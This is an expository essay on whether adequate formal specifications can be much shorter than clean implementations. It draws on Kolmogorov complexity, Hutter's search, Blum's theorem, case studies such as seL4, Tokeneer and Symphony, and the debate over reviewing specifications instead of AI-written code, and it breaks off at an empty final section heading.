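# How Complex Required Behavior Limits How Short a Specification Can Be

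## Reviewing specifications instead of code, and the objection from length

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program does what a written specification requires. For decades it was slow work for specialists, and most industrial programmers never encountered it. AI systems that write code and proofs together have reduced the effort, and some researchers now propose that people review the specification instead of the code, while a machine checks the proof. This saves work only if the specification is shorter than the code or easier to judge. Critics reply that for much real software it is neither, because the required behavior is so detailed.

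### A sorting routine as an example

A *specification* is a precise statement of the allowed behaviors of a system. An *implementation* is a program that produces behavior. For a routine that sorts a list of numbers, the usual specification has two clauses: the output is ordered, and it has the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications* (2023) takes a formal version from a textbook by Andrew Appel. In slightly simplified notation it reads

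`for all l: sorted(a(l)) and permutation(l, a(l))`

where *l* is any list, *a* is the algorithm, and a permutation is a reordering. Nothing here fixes how *a* works. Insertion sort, which puts each element in turn into its place in an already ordered list, satisfies the formula, and so do quicksort and merge sort. The specification picks out a set of programs, and any member of the set will do.

A *test oracle* is a procedure that decides whether the specification allows an observed behavior. An oracle for sorting is easy to write. It runs the routine, compares each element of the output with its neighbor, and then counts the elements. In *The Specification Spectrum*, Benjamin Livshits, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, gives a short sorting oracle for use with a tool that generates thousands of random lists. His version only compares neighbors, so a routine that returned an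 empty list for every input would pass. A specification is *adequate* if every program that satisfies it is acceptable to the people who wanted the system. Order alone is therefore not an adequate specification for sorting.

A *machine-checked proof of correctness* covers all of a program's inputs, whereas tests sample only some. The proof is a derivation, in a formal language, showing that the program satisfies the specification, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof establishes only that a theorem follows from certain definitions and axioms. It does not establish that the formal model matches the running code, or that the specification matches what anybody wanted.

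One description is a *refinement* of another if it allows only behaviors that the other also allows. Insertion sort refines the two-clause specification, and *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) puts the contract in one module and insertion sort in another that refines it. Refinement is transitive, so if a fast, intricate sorting routine refines a simple one, and the simple one refines the two clauses, then the fast routine also satisfies the two clauses. A reader who trusts the proofs needs to read only those clauses.

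### Kleppmann's proposal

In *Prediction*, a blog post from December of that year, Kleppmann (2025) argued that programmers could state the properties they want, have an AI system write the code and the proof, and ignore the code as they now ignore the machine code a compiler produces. The seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009, and its proof of correctness took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. For most software, bugs cost less than such a proof. Kleppmann argues that language models change this because they can write proof scripts. Their fabrications do little harm, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. AI also raises the demand for proofs because it produces more code than people can read.

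The part of this prediction about proof has held up well. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype built with Microsoft Research, implements the whole workflow. Team members review a document of intent, the formalizable parts become a specification, and the Verus verifier checks the agent's code against it. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study in online banking, nobody inspected the code line by line as it evolved. A conservation rule and its proof carried over unchanged from one-time operations to scheduled ones while the generated code grew substantially. This is the pattern the proposal needs, but the study judged correctness from logged simulation output and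 presents its results as observations, not controlled measurements.

Kleppmann grants that the difficulty will move to the specification, and that reading and writing specifications takes expertise. He calls this progress because writing a specification is far easier than writing a proof by hand. That is true, but someone who reviews the specification instead of the code needs to know how the two compare. Where the proof is 23 times as long as the program, a specification could be much shorter than the proof and still longer than the program.

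### The objection

*User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) says that formal verification is based on the premise that specifications are much simpler to understand than programs, and that its usefulness becomes unclear when they are longer or harder to read. Livshits thinks that outside tidy domains specifications normally are longer or harder, which he calls "specification inversion". For a chaotic real-world application, he says, writing the full formal specification is "often significantly harder and longer than writing the application itself". He adds that a programmer ordinarily works out a mental specification while coding, so a formal specification probably takes more thought per line than code does.

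Livshits gives no measurements, and he is talking about the work of writing specifications, whereas the proposal depends on how much work it takes to read them. But critics of program verification made a similar complaint in 1979, arguing that specifications of production systems are often about as large as the systems. Leslie Lamport, who answered them that year in a *Letter to the Editor*, later said they had made "some excellent observations" and drawn some wrong conclusions. Gavran (2026) returns to the dispute in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* because AI coding has revived interest in verification, since agents leave programmers with a poor understanding of their own programs and also make proofs easier to produce.

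A defender of the proposal can easily produce short specifications, but most of them do not answer Livshits's objection. The shortest is a predicate defined as true, an example given in *Verified but Vacuous* (2026). A verifier will accept a proof of it, but the proof excludes no program. Anthropic's results, described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), cover normal exit without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for inputs under 64 megabytes. This guarantee is valuable and short to state, but it leaves open what the libraries are supposed to compute. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing compressed data returns the original. That property can be stated in one line, but a program that left every file unchanged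 would also satisfy it.

Weak specifications are common when models write them. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of real software issues, includes an audit in which an adversary tries to write a program that passes verification but that a reader of the issue would call wrong. Together with the benchmark's other checks, the audit rejected between a third and a half of the specifications that models wrote in one setting, and close to two thirds in another. GitHub Next calls proofs against such weak specifications "vibe verification". The objection from length therefore has to be about adequate specifications. The objection is that some systems have a high *length floor*, which is the length of their shortest adequate specification.

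### Three claims about length

People who press the objection tend to run together three claims, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

One claim is that a specification cannot be shorter than the shortest acceptable program. This compares minimum lengths over all possible texts, so it has to be settled by mathematics, not by a survey of existing software. The next section sets out what can be proved. By itself, the claim would tell a reviewer little, because the shortest acceptable program is seldom one that anybody would run. For example, the shortest sorting program may well be one that tries every reordering of the list until it finds one that is in order. At a billion attempts per second, sorting thirty numbers this way could take longer than the age of the universe.

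A more practical claim is that, for some systems, no adequate specification can be much shorter than a *clean implementation*, meaning a program that covers the same scope as the specification and is written for clarity, without performance tricks or unrelated features. (A later section covers Gonzalez and Wayne on whether writing such a specification is just programming in another language.) The evidence for this claim is measured pairs of specifications and programs. However, an existing long specification shows only that the minimum length is no greater than its own, since a shorter one might exist. To argue that the minimum is high, one has to examine which parts of the long specification users could do without.

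The remaining claim is that specifications of this size are too long for people to review reliably. This claim and the one about clean implementations can each be true without the other. A specification one tenth the size of a million-line system would still have 100,000 lines to review, while one as long as the code may be easier to review than the code if it leaves out caching, memory management and concurrency. Only experiments with people can settle whether they can review such specifications reliably, and few exist. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a limit of 1,500 words or 15 minutes of reading for specifications in ordinary prose, but only as a rule of thumb. *AfterVibe* (2026) argues that people should review specifications instead of code, but leaves to future work whether they can do so well.

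The limited experimental evidence suggests that length is not the only problem with reviewing specifications. *STL* (2023) tested how well people validate specifications in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, and compared the results with an earlier study. Its participants, who had to judge all possible behaviors of a system, did worse than the earlier participants, who judged one given behavior. The earlier participants also had more difficulty with mismatches than with matches. This is a problem for the proposal, since a reviewer's job is to catch wrong specifications.

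### Measuring length

The most common measure of length is the number of lines, excluding blank lines and comments. It is crude, but *Software is infrastructure* (2025) quotes the view that no available measure predicts effort or error rates better. That view supports counting lines of code, but it does not justify using line counts to compare a program in one language with a specification in another.

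*Comparative Study of Eight Formal Specifications of the Message Authenticator Algorithm* (Garavel and Marsso, 2018) shows how badly specifications can fare in such comparisons. The algorithm dates from 1983, and banks used it to detect tampering with messages. It is small, and a given key and message yield exactly one 32-bit result. Its designers published it with a C program of 182 lines and a BASIC program of 227 lines. The C program needs 31 more lines to handle long messages as the later standard requires. The eight formal specifications compare as follows.

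| Language and year | Lines of specification | Lines of C code it imports |
|---|---|---|
| VDM, 1990 | 275 | none |
| Z, 1991 | 608 | none |
| LOTOS, 1991 | 438 | none |
| LOTOS, 1992 | 641 | 63 |
| LNT, 2016 | 543 | about 63 |
| REC, 2017 | 1,575 | none |
| LOTOS, 2017 | 266 | 157 |
| LNT, 2017 | 268 | 136 |

The longest specification is nearly six times as long as the shortest, though both describe the same algorithm. Much of the difference comes from what each notation provides. REC has no built-in arithmetic, so its specification defines 32-bit addition and multiplication from single bits, and it also contains 203 test cases. Style matters as well, since the LOTOS version shrank from 704 lines to 423 between 1992 and 2017, counting imported C code, while staying in the same language. When a specification and a program in another notation differ in length by a factor of two or three,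 the notation alone could account for the difference.

Counting tokens, the individual names, numbers and operators of a language, removes the effect of layout. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012) reports about 2,500 tokens of C and 7,700 tokens of annotations. Counting characters is simpler. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) did this for tasks in which a model must write code that meets a formal specification, and found that specification length was the weakest of its three predictors of success. Solution length was a better predictor, and a short specification can require a long solution. A third option is to run both texts through the same compression program and compare their compressed sizes, which discounts repetition and long names. Compressed size comes closest to measuring the amount of detail in a text, but people have to read the uncompressed version.

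No unit of length makes a specification comparable with its code if the two counts include different things. Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure room, has a public specification in the notation Z and an implementation in the language Ada. *Predictive Software Measures based on Z Specifications* (2012) reports 4,808 lines of formal Z within 11,356 lines of text, and 11,807 lines of executable Ada, or 34,769 with comments. The formal Z is 41 percent as long as the executable Ada. The whole Z document, including the explanatory prose that a reviewer would in practice want, is 96 percent as long. Other published figures combine the specification with the proof, although a reviewer who trusts the checker can skip the proof. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* reports an average of 1.14 lines of specification and proof for each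 line of code and tests, with a range from 0.27 to 4.31.

The choice of program also affects how much shorter a specification seems than the code. The two-clause specification of sorting is far shorter than the 500 lines of C for Timsort in *A Verified Timsort C Implementation in Isabelle/HOL* (2018), but nearly all of that difference comes from Timsort's optimizations for speed. Insertion sort takes about ten lines in a functional language, and the definitions of "sorted" and "permutation" take roughly as many if they are written out instead of borrowed from a library.

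The same thing happens in *Kirk, Scotty, and Spock*, a programmer's account of having Claude write a verified routine for fast exponentiation. The interface, which holds the specification, came to about 25 percent of the code, and the programmer would read that and only glance at the rest. Claude's first attempt had a body of over 130 lines, and a fresh start brought it down to 50, so the specification's share depended heavily on how tidy the code was. The interface defines a power as 1 if the exponent is zero, and otherwise as the base times the next lower power. This definition is already a complete, though slow, program for exponentiation, so the specification is no shorter than a clean implementation.

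A specification looks better to review than the bloated code an AI system actually produces, which somebody would otherwise have to read. But a reviewer can also avoid the bloat by asking for a clean implementation, reading it, and having the machine prove that the fast version refines it. The clean implementation is then the specification. Any further benefit of the proposal depends on finding an adequate specification much shorter than the clean implementation.

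## What can be proved about the length of a specification

Mathematics cannot say how long the specification of a particular file system has to be, but it does connect the length of specifications to the length of programs. The connection runs through *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, in a fixed programming language. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the definition as

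`K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }`

where *x* is the object written as a string of bits, *U* is an interpreter for the fixed language, and *l(p)* is the length of the program *p* in bits. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. For a string with no regularity at all, the best available program is a print command followed by the string itself.

The choice of language changes K by at most a constant. Putting an interpreter for language A, written in language B, in front of an A program turns it into a B program. Every object's complexity in B therefore exceeds its complexity in A by at most the length of that interpreter.

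### Counting descriptions

Most objects have no description much shorter than themselves, and the proof only requires counting. There are 2^n strings of *n* bits. A description that saves *k* bits or more has at most *n − k* bits, and the number of such descriptions is

`1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(n−k) = 2^(n−k+1) − 1`

Each description picks out at most one string, so fewer than 2^(n−k+1) of the 2^n strings of *n* bits can have a description at least *k* bits shorter than the string itself. That is less than one in 2^(k−1). Fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by 21 bits, or about three characters of text.

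The argument holds for any kind of description, such as a program, a logical formula or a paragraph of English, as long as each description picks out a single object. The result therefore applies directly to a *tight specification*, one that allows exactly one response to each input.

Suppose an insurer uses ten yes/no conditions to decide whether to pay a claim, refuse it, ask for documents, or refer it to a supervisor. The full decision table has 2^10 = 1,024 rows. Recording one of four outcomes takes two bits per row, so the table takes 2,048 bits, and there are 2^2,048 possible tables. A tight specification has to distinguish the insurer's table from all the others. If the insurer filled in the rows arbitrarily, almost certainly no specification in any notation is much shorter than 2,048 bits.

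That is only 256 bytes, but each added condition doubles the table. With 20 conditions and two outcomes, the table has 1,048,576 rows of one bit each, or 131,072 bytes. At 40 characters per line and eight bits of information per character, it would fill more than 3,200 lines. Readable text carries far less than eight bits per character, so a version people could review would be longer still.

A program that implements an arbitrary table has the same difficulty, since it consists of the table and a few lines that look up a row. This is the clearest case of the objection from length, because the specification and the program are both about as long as the table, and reviewing one takes as much reading as reviewing the other.

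Real tables are seldom arbitrary. If the outcome depends on only three of the twenty conditions, eight rows are enough. How regular actual rules are is an empirical question, covered in the section on tax, benefit and billing rules. Users may also not care what happens in some rows. A *loose specification*, which is precise but allows several responses in some situations, can leave those rows open.

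### Turning a specification into a program by search

Counting tells us about most members of a large collection, but a reviewer has one particular system. For a single system, one can compare specifications with programs directly. Let *S* be an adequate specification, and suppose that some program *provably* satisfies it, meaning that a fixed formal system contains a proof. Now consider a program that does the following:

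1. List all the proofs in the formal system, shortest first.
2. Read the last line of each proof.
3. Stop at the first proof whose last line states, for some program *p*, that *p* satisfies *S*.
4. Run *p* on the input.

The search stops, because by assumption at least one such proof exists. If the formal system proves only true statements, the program *p* that the search finds satisfies *S*, and *p* is acceptable because *S* is adequate. The search program gives the same output as *p* on every input. Its text consists of *S*, including a mark to show where *S* ends, and the code for listing and checking proofs. This code is the same for every specification, so its length is a constant *c*. So some program with acceptable output has length at most |S| + c, where |S| is the length of *S*. An adequate specification can therefore be at most *c* shorter than the shortest program with acceptable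 output.

The assumption that some program provably satisfies *S* is necessary. Without this assumption, the specification "false" would be adequate, because no program satisfies it and so no unacceptable program does.

Users usually care about speed as well as output, and the search program is far too slow to use, so the argument needs a small change. If step 4 prints the text of *p* instead of running it, the result is a program of length about |S| + c that prints an acceptable program, which will be fast enough if *S* demands speed. So K(p) is at most |S| + c. The text of *p* may be much longer than that, because K(p) is the length of the shortest program that prints *p*.

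An upper bound is easier to find. Take any acceptable program *p* and write the specification "behave as this program does", followed by the text of *p*. Every program with the same behavior is acceptable, and if speed matters, one more clause can limit the number of steps to twice what *p* takes. Instead of quoting *p* in full, the specification can quote the shortest program that prints *p*, which brings its length down to K(p) plus another constant, *c'*. With the minimum taken over all acceptable programs, the two bounds together are

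`min K(p) − c  ≤  length floor  ≤  min K(p) + c'`

The lower bound on a specification's length applies only if some program provably satisfies the specification. If slow programs are acceptable, min K(p) is also the length of the shortest acceptable program, up to a constant. Such a specification therefore cannot be shorter than the shortest acceptable program by more than a constant.

The upper bound also limits what Livshits's "specification inversion" can mean. People may well write specifications longer than the application, but the shortest adequate specification is longer by at most a constant, because the application can serve as its own specification. This doesn't help a reviewer, who would still have to read the program.

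### Levin's search and Hutter's algorithm

*Levin search*, named after Leonid Levin, is a search program of this kind for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding a number *y* for which *g*(*y*) = *x*, given *x* and a known function *g*. It runs all programs in parallel, gives each program *p* a share 2^(−l(p)) of the computing time, where l(p) is the length of *p* in bits, and checks every output. If *p* solves the problem, the whole search takes at most 2^(l(p)) times as long as running *p* and checking its answer. For a program of only 100 bits, that factor is about 10^30.

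Checking single outputs is not enough for most specifications, which make demands about all inputs. Hutter's algorithm therefore searches through proofs, as the search program above does, but it also looks for speed. It starts from a slow program or a formal specification, *p\**, and divides its time among three processes. One process, with 10 percent of the time, lists proofs and collects programs that provably compute the same function as *p\**, each with a proved limit on its running time. Another 10 percent goes to working out those limits for the input at hand. The remaining 80 percent goes to running whichever program currently has the lowest limit. Hutter proves that the total time on input *x* is at most

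`5·t(x) + d·time_t(x) + c`

for every program that provably computes the function within *t(x)* steps. Here *time_t(x)* is the time needed to compute the limit itself, and *d* and *c* are constants that depend on the program but not on *x*.

The algorithm consists of a fixed amount of code plus *p\**, which can be the shortest program that provably computes the function. Hutter concludes that the resulting program is both among the shortest for its function and, for large enough inputs, within a factor of about five of the fastest. This might suggest that brevity and speed never conflict, and that the shortest acceptable program is a reasonable stand-in for a clean implementation.

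The constants rule that out. The additive constant is at least 40 times 2^(m+1), where *m* is the length in bits of the correctness proof the search must find. A 1,000-bit proof would fit in 125 characters, but the search for it could take more than 10^300 steps.

Hutter's example is multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices. The schoolbook method takes about 2n^3 operations, while Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes a constant times n^2.81. Given only the schoolbook method, Hutter's algorithm would match Strassen's speed, to within a factor of about five, on sufficiently large matrices. It would do the same for any faster method that has a proof of correctness and a proved, quickly computable time limit. But no physical computer could store a matrix large enough for Hutter's algorithm to save time.

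Hutter credits a further obstacle to Peter van Emde Boas. Hutter's algorithm is correct, but the formal system it searches cannot prove this. Such a proof would establish the system's consistency, which a consistent system of this strength cannot prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A workflow that accepts only code with a checked proof would therefore reject the algorithm. The simpler search program in the lower bound avoids this problem because it always stops at the same proof, and the formal system can verify that finite computation step by step.

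### Why a clean implementation can be much longer

The bounds apply to the shortest way of generating an acceptable program, which may be a search that nobody could run. The program people need can be far longer, so the bounds do not establish the claim that matters to reviewers, which is about how specifications compare in length with clean implementations.

Factoring, for example, can be specified in one line: return the primes, in ascending order, whose product is *n*. A program of about ten lines satisfies this specification by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on as divisors. If users only need to factor small numbers, this program is a good clean implementation, and reading the specification instead saves little. But if *n* has 1,024 bits and is the product of two primes of equal length, trial division needs around 10^154 steps. The number field sieve, the method used for record factorizations,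 is much faster, but programs that implement it run to many thousands of lines, and cleaning up the code will not reduce it to ten. The specification is still one line, or two if it includes a time limit.

*Time-bounded complexity* measures this trade-off between length and running time. It is the length of the shortest program that produces an object within a given number of steps. Tightening the time limit can lengthen the shortest program but never shorten it. With no limit, a program can search for any method that a short specification determines instead of containing it, so the method adds nothing to the length.

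In *On the Size of Machines* (1967), Manuel Blum proved that a function's shortest program can be far longer in a *total* language, where every program halts, than in a general-purpose language. For any total language and any computable blow-up, such as from n to 2^(2^n), some function has a program in the total language, but its shortest program there exceeds its shortest program in a general-purpose language by that blow-up. Robert Harper explains the result in his blog post *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014).

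A language can be made total by giving every program a counter that stops it after n^2 steps on inputs of length *n*. Blum's theorem then gives a function that has a short general program but only enormous programs with counters. Any general program that always computes this function within n^2 steps must also be enormous, because attaching the counter would add only a few characters and leave its output unchanged. The short program must therefore take more than n^2 steps on some inputs.

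In a related result, Helm and Young (1971) proved in *On size vs. efficiency for programs admitting speed-ups* that, for certain functions, a program much more efficient than any given one must also be much larger. The necessary growth in size outpaces every computable function.

Harper explains Blum's theorem by saying that a program in a total language has to contain the reason it halts. He illustrates this with the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In a general-purpose language, four equations define it. If either number is zero, the answer is the other one. Otherwise, the program subtracts the smaller from the larger and repeats until they are equal or one is zero. A short argument about the sum of the two numbers shows that this process ends. In a total language whose only loop counts down by one, the same function is painful to write, because the code must include a countdown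 that guarantees it halts. Keeping the proof outside the program lets the code stay short. Kleppmann's proposal has this advantage too, since a machine checks the proof and nobody needs to read it.

None of this shows that any real system has a specification much shorter than its clean implementation. Blum's theorem guarantees only that bad cases exist, and one can reply, as Harper's post acknowledges, that they never come up in practice. The bounds do help distinguish two reasons why a program might be long. A factoring program is long because a fast method is hard to find, and a specification can leave the method out. A program built around an arbitrary decision table is long because it contains many independent choices, and an adequate specification has to repeat every choice that users depend on. The claim about clean implementations is therefore plausible only for systems whose clean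 code consists mostly of such choices.

### Specifications that no program provably satisfies

The lower bound assumed that some program provably satisfies the specification. Without that assumption, a specification can be shorter than every acceptable program by any computable factor. Consider this one:

*Print the number that is one greater than the largest number printed by any halting program of at most a billion bits.*

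The specification "Print one more than the largest number that any program of at most a billion bits prints before halting" has fewer than 150 characters, but every program that satisfies it has more than a billion bits. The largest number exists because there are finitely many programs of at most a billion bits, and a sufficiently long program could print its successor digit by digit. No program of a billion bits or fewer can do so, because the successor exceeds every number such a program prints. Replacing "a billion" with 2^(2^100) widens the gap enormously without lengthening the specification. Now suppose a program of far fewer than a billion bits searches the proofs of a sound formal system for one showing that some particular program satisfies the original specification, and then runs that program. If such a proof existed, the search program would find it and print the number, which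 is impossible for a program that short. So there is no such proof, and the search never ends.

Computer scientists call gaps of this size *non-recursive trade-offs*, meaning that no computable function bounds them. Kutrib (2005), in *The phenomenon of non-recursive trade-offs*, surveys cases in which the gain in economy of description "can be arbitrary". The field goes back to 1971, when Albert Meyer and Michael Fischer compared grammars with finite automata, machines that read a string using a fixed number of internal states. Beigel and Gasarch (2015), in *On the Sizes of DPDAs, PDAs, LBAs*, restate the result in a sharper form. Any function that bounds the size of the automaton in terms of the size of the grammar would make it possible to decide which programs halt, so no such function is computable.

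In 1980, Juris Hartmanis gave a simple proof of a similar result about *pushdown automata*, which are finite automata with a stack for memory. A pushdown automaton is nondeterministic if it can have more than one possible next move, and deterministic otherwise. Even when some deterministic automaton accepts the same inputs as a nondeterministic one, no computable function of the nondeterministic automaton's size bounds the size of the smallest such deterministic automaton.

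This left open whether one could compute a bound by inspecting the guessing machine rather than using only its size. Hay (1982), in *On the Recursion-Theoretic Complexity of Relative Succinctness of Representations of Languages*, proved that one cannot. The reason must be that some of these machines are equivalent to machines that don't guess, but the equivalence has no proof. If every such pair had a proof, one could search for it, find the equivalent machine, and measure it. Hay also found that inspection works when a general program accepts exactly *k* strings. One can run the program until it has accepted all *k*, then build a finite automaton that accepts the same strings. The automaton's size is computable from the program, but no computable function of the program's length bounds it.

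These theorems have less bearing on software than their statements suggest, because a general parsing program can execute a grammar or a guessing machine directly, with only a constant amount of extra code. They therefore show that restricted kinds of machine can be very long, not that a specification can be shorter than every program. Beigel and Gasarch point out that the extreme gaps use "unnatural" languages, constructed only to prove a theorem. For natural languages, they prove a smaller but still enormous gap, in which a guessing machine has size proportional to *n* but every machine without guessing has size doubly exponential in *n*.

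This exception does not help the proposal to review specifications instead of code. That review requires a checked proof that the program satisfies the specification, and the exception covers only specifications for which there is no such proof.

### The constant at real sizes

The constant *c* covers the rules of logic, a definition of the programming language, and the code that lists and checks proofs, which together could take several thousand lines for a realistic language. The lower bound would then be useless for a short specification. For example, two clauses are enough to specify sorting, but the theorem guarantees only a program of at most two lines plus several thousand, while insertion sort needs about ten. A few thousand lines make little difference to a specification of 100,000 lines. The theorem is therefore informative only about large systems, which are also the systems that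 the objection from length is about.

A constant can also hide the detail in dispute. If a language had a one-word command for the whole behavior of a POSIX file system, the standard kind on Unix-like machines, the specification would shrink to one word, but the command's definition would be part of the constant. A fair comparison requires fixing the language before looking at the system and counting every definition that the reader does not already know. The REC specification of the Message Authenticator Algorithm, which had to include its own arithmetic, shows the same effect on a small scale.

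The difference in length between two notations is sure to stay within a constant only if both are general-purpose languages. Veldhuizen's *Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming* gives an example with regular expressions, a restricted notation for patterns in text. To recognize strings with an odd number of *a*s and an even number of *b*s, a program needs only two counters that switch between odd and even, while Veldhuizen's regular expression has more than sixty symbols and is close to unreadable. It follows from Blum's work that some C programs that recognize regular patterns would become 10^100 times longer as regular expressions. A machine can automatically answer more questions about specifications in a restricted notation, but a team that chooses one may have to accept longer specifications.

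### Why nobody can certify that a specification is as short as possible

No algorithm computes K. An algorithm can approach it from above by running more and more programs and recording the shortest one so far that prints the object. But some of the shorter programs will still be running, and no general method can tell whether they will ever halt.

Even this approach fails for the behavior of a program, as opposed to a fixed string, because no algorithm can decide whether two programs behave alike on all inputs. Hutter therefore considers the shortest program that *provably* behaves like a given one. A search through proofs can approach that program's length from above. An AI system could do something similar with specifications by proposing shorter and shorter versions, each with a checked proof that it is equivalent to the last. However, the system would have no general way to determine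 when to stop.

Gregory Chaitin proved a stronger limit in the 1970s. For any consistent formal system that can express basic facts about programs, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular *x*. Suppose instead that the system could prove such a statement for every L. Then a program could list proofs until it reached one ending in a statement of the form "K(x) > L", and print that *x*. The program consists of a fixed part and the digits of L, so its length is a constant plus about log L, which is less than L when L is large. It would therefore print an object that no program of length L or less can print, which is a contradiction.

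Coquand (2026) reports a machine-checked version of this argument in *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem*. Claude wrote all the code, in the proof language Agda. The checked theorem includes a procedure that would convert any proof of such a lower bound into a proof that 0 = 1. Coquand emphasizes that the argument depends on a program whose running time does not count toward its size. The search program in the lower bound on specifications is likewise short because its running time does not count.

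The limit L is only a little larger than the length of a program that lists the theorems of the formal system. For standard mathematics, such a program is much shorter than the million or so bits of the decision table with 20 conditions. Fewer than one in a million of those tables have a description that saves 21 bits, but standard mathematics cannot prove, for any particular table, that no such description exists. Likewise, anyone can show that a specification of this size is longer than necessary by writing a shorter one, but standard mathematics cannot prove that it has reached its length floor.

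Any argument that a real system needs a long specification therefore has to depend on where the details came from. If the insurer had filled in its table by tossing coins, the counting argument would show that a shorter specification was overwhelmingly unlikely. But legislators and standards committees do not choose rules at random. Their rules may follow from a few principles with a list of exceptions, in which case the shortest specification is about as long as the principles and the exceptions that users rely on.

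## Whether writing a complete specification is programming in another language

As in the factoring example, a specification can be far shorter than any usable program. Many programmers doubt that this happens in ordinary work. In their experience, someone who tries to write down everything a program must do ends up writing the program. Gabriella Gonzalez, a Haskell programmer, argues this in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), on the blog Haskell for all.

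### The Symphony specification

Gonzalez's example is Symphony, an OpenAI system that takes tasks from a project-management board and gives each one to a coding agent. OpenAI published a specification that anyone can give to an agent to implement, along with one implementation in the language Elixir. *Open-source spec para sa Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes Symphony as technically just the specification file. Lossless Group counted 2,169 lines in the file.

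Gonzalez points out that much of the file reads like code. It lists the fields of each data record with their types. It has a formula for the number of agents that may start, and another for the delay, in milliseconds, after the *n*-th failed attempt:

`delay = min(10000 · 2^(n−1), maximum)`

With the default maximum, the system waits 10 seconds after the first failure, doubles the wait after each further failure, and never waits more than five minutes. The file also contains the startup routine in pseudocode and a summary of settings that repeats earlier material to help coding agents. Gonzalez concludes that a document precise enough to reliably generate a working program has to turn into code or something very like it.

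For support, Gonzalez quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who doubted that instructing machines in ordinary language would make people's work easier. His evidence was that Greek mathematics stalled because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and that later progress depended on the formal symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole. This is a good argument against writing specifications in prose, but it does not show that a precise specification must be a program. Mathematicians use those symbols to write equations and propositions, which need not tell a machine what to do.

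Gonzalez also tested the specification by having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, implement it in Haskell. The resulting program had several bugs. Even when it ran without error messages, it made no progress on the simple test task of creating an empty repository. Gonzalez sees the same problem with YAML, a format for configuration files. Its specification is extremely detailed and comes with a conformance test suite, yet most implementations do not fully conform.

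A program can be faulty because its specification has a gap or because the implementation doesn't follow the specification, and Gonzalez does not separate the two causes. The YAML case suggests the second, since an implementation can fail to conform only where the specification defines what it should do. A proof checker would catch such errors. If the Haskell version failed because of a gap, Symphony's specification was incomplete, but that does not show that a complete one would have to be code.

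This was also a single run by a single agent. All Things How reports that OpenAI had its agent Codex implement the specification in five more languages to find ambiguities. In *Specification based programming*, on the blog Shape of Code, Derek Jones suggests testing implementations of the same specification against each other. If two behave differently, either the specification allows both behaviors or at least one implementation is wrong.

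According to Gonzalez, the specification is one sixth the size of the Elixir implementation, which is surprisingly short if the specification is really code. Gonzalez argues that it is short because it is still too vague, and that with much more detail it would resemble the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story that is as large as the empire it depicts. But nobody has measured how much text is missing, and some of the existing text could be cut. If users only need the waits to grow up to some limit, one short sentence can replace the formula. OpenAI also calls the Elixir version a prototype for evaluation, so its size may not show how large a clean implementation would be.

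Gonzalez calls parts of the document "slop", meaning sentences shaped like a specification but without a coherent purpose. Some independent evidence suggests that AI systems write such text. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports on a September 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German conference center. Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed presented preliminary results there from a study in which people and AI agents worked on designing search-and-rescue drones. The agents wrote well-formed documents, but they fixed details too early and lost track of the context. Castillo-Effen calls these documents "specifictions". The length of such a document is a poor measure of how much detail the users needed.

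### Specifications as sets of programs

Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal methods, rejects the slogan in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*. A specification allows a set of programs, and code is one program in that set, so the two differ whenever the set contains more than one program.

Wayne imagines a businessperson who asks for a tool that converts miles to kilometers. The request leaves open whether the tool is a website, a phone app or a typed command, and many programs would satisfy it but disappoint the businessperson. Asking for a text box on a website rules out many of those programs, but still leaves open how the result appears and whether a mile counts as 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609 kilometers. If the businessperson would be happy with any of the remaining programs, the specification is *sufficient* and needs no further detail.

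Wayne is right that a specification corresponds to a set of programs, but this does not determine how long the specification must be. Even a specification that fixes every response allows many programs, because renaming a variable produces a different program with the same behavior. Countless programs implement the insurer's arbitrary decision table, for example, yet its specification is still about as long as the shortest of them.

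The definition is more useful for comparing notations. *Expressive Power of Specification Languages* (Hayes, 1998) treats a specification as a set of implementations and shows that no specification language is universal. One way to see this is that the texts of any language can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many sets of programs to number this way, so every language leaves some sets without a description. An ordinary program, read as a specification of its own behavior, can describe only a set of programs that all behave alike, so a specification that allows several behaviors needs a more expressive notation.

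Part of the dispute is about what "specification" means. According to Chechik and colleagues, some participants at the Dagstuhl seminar used the word for a description of expected behavior, while others applied it to nearly every software artifact, including code. The participants gave up on a definition and agreed to discuss properties instead, such as whether a specification is formal, readable or easy to modify. Partridge and Galton had also found no single agreed meaning thirty years earlier, in *The Specification of 'Specification'* (1995). In the broad usage, all code is trivially a specification, but a reviewer still needs to know whether there is something shorter than the code to read.

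### Good faith when an AI system writes the code

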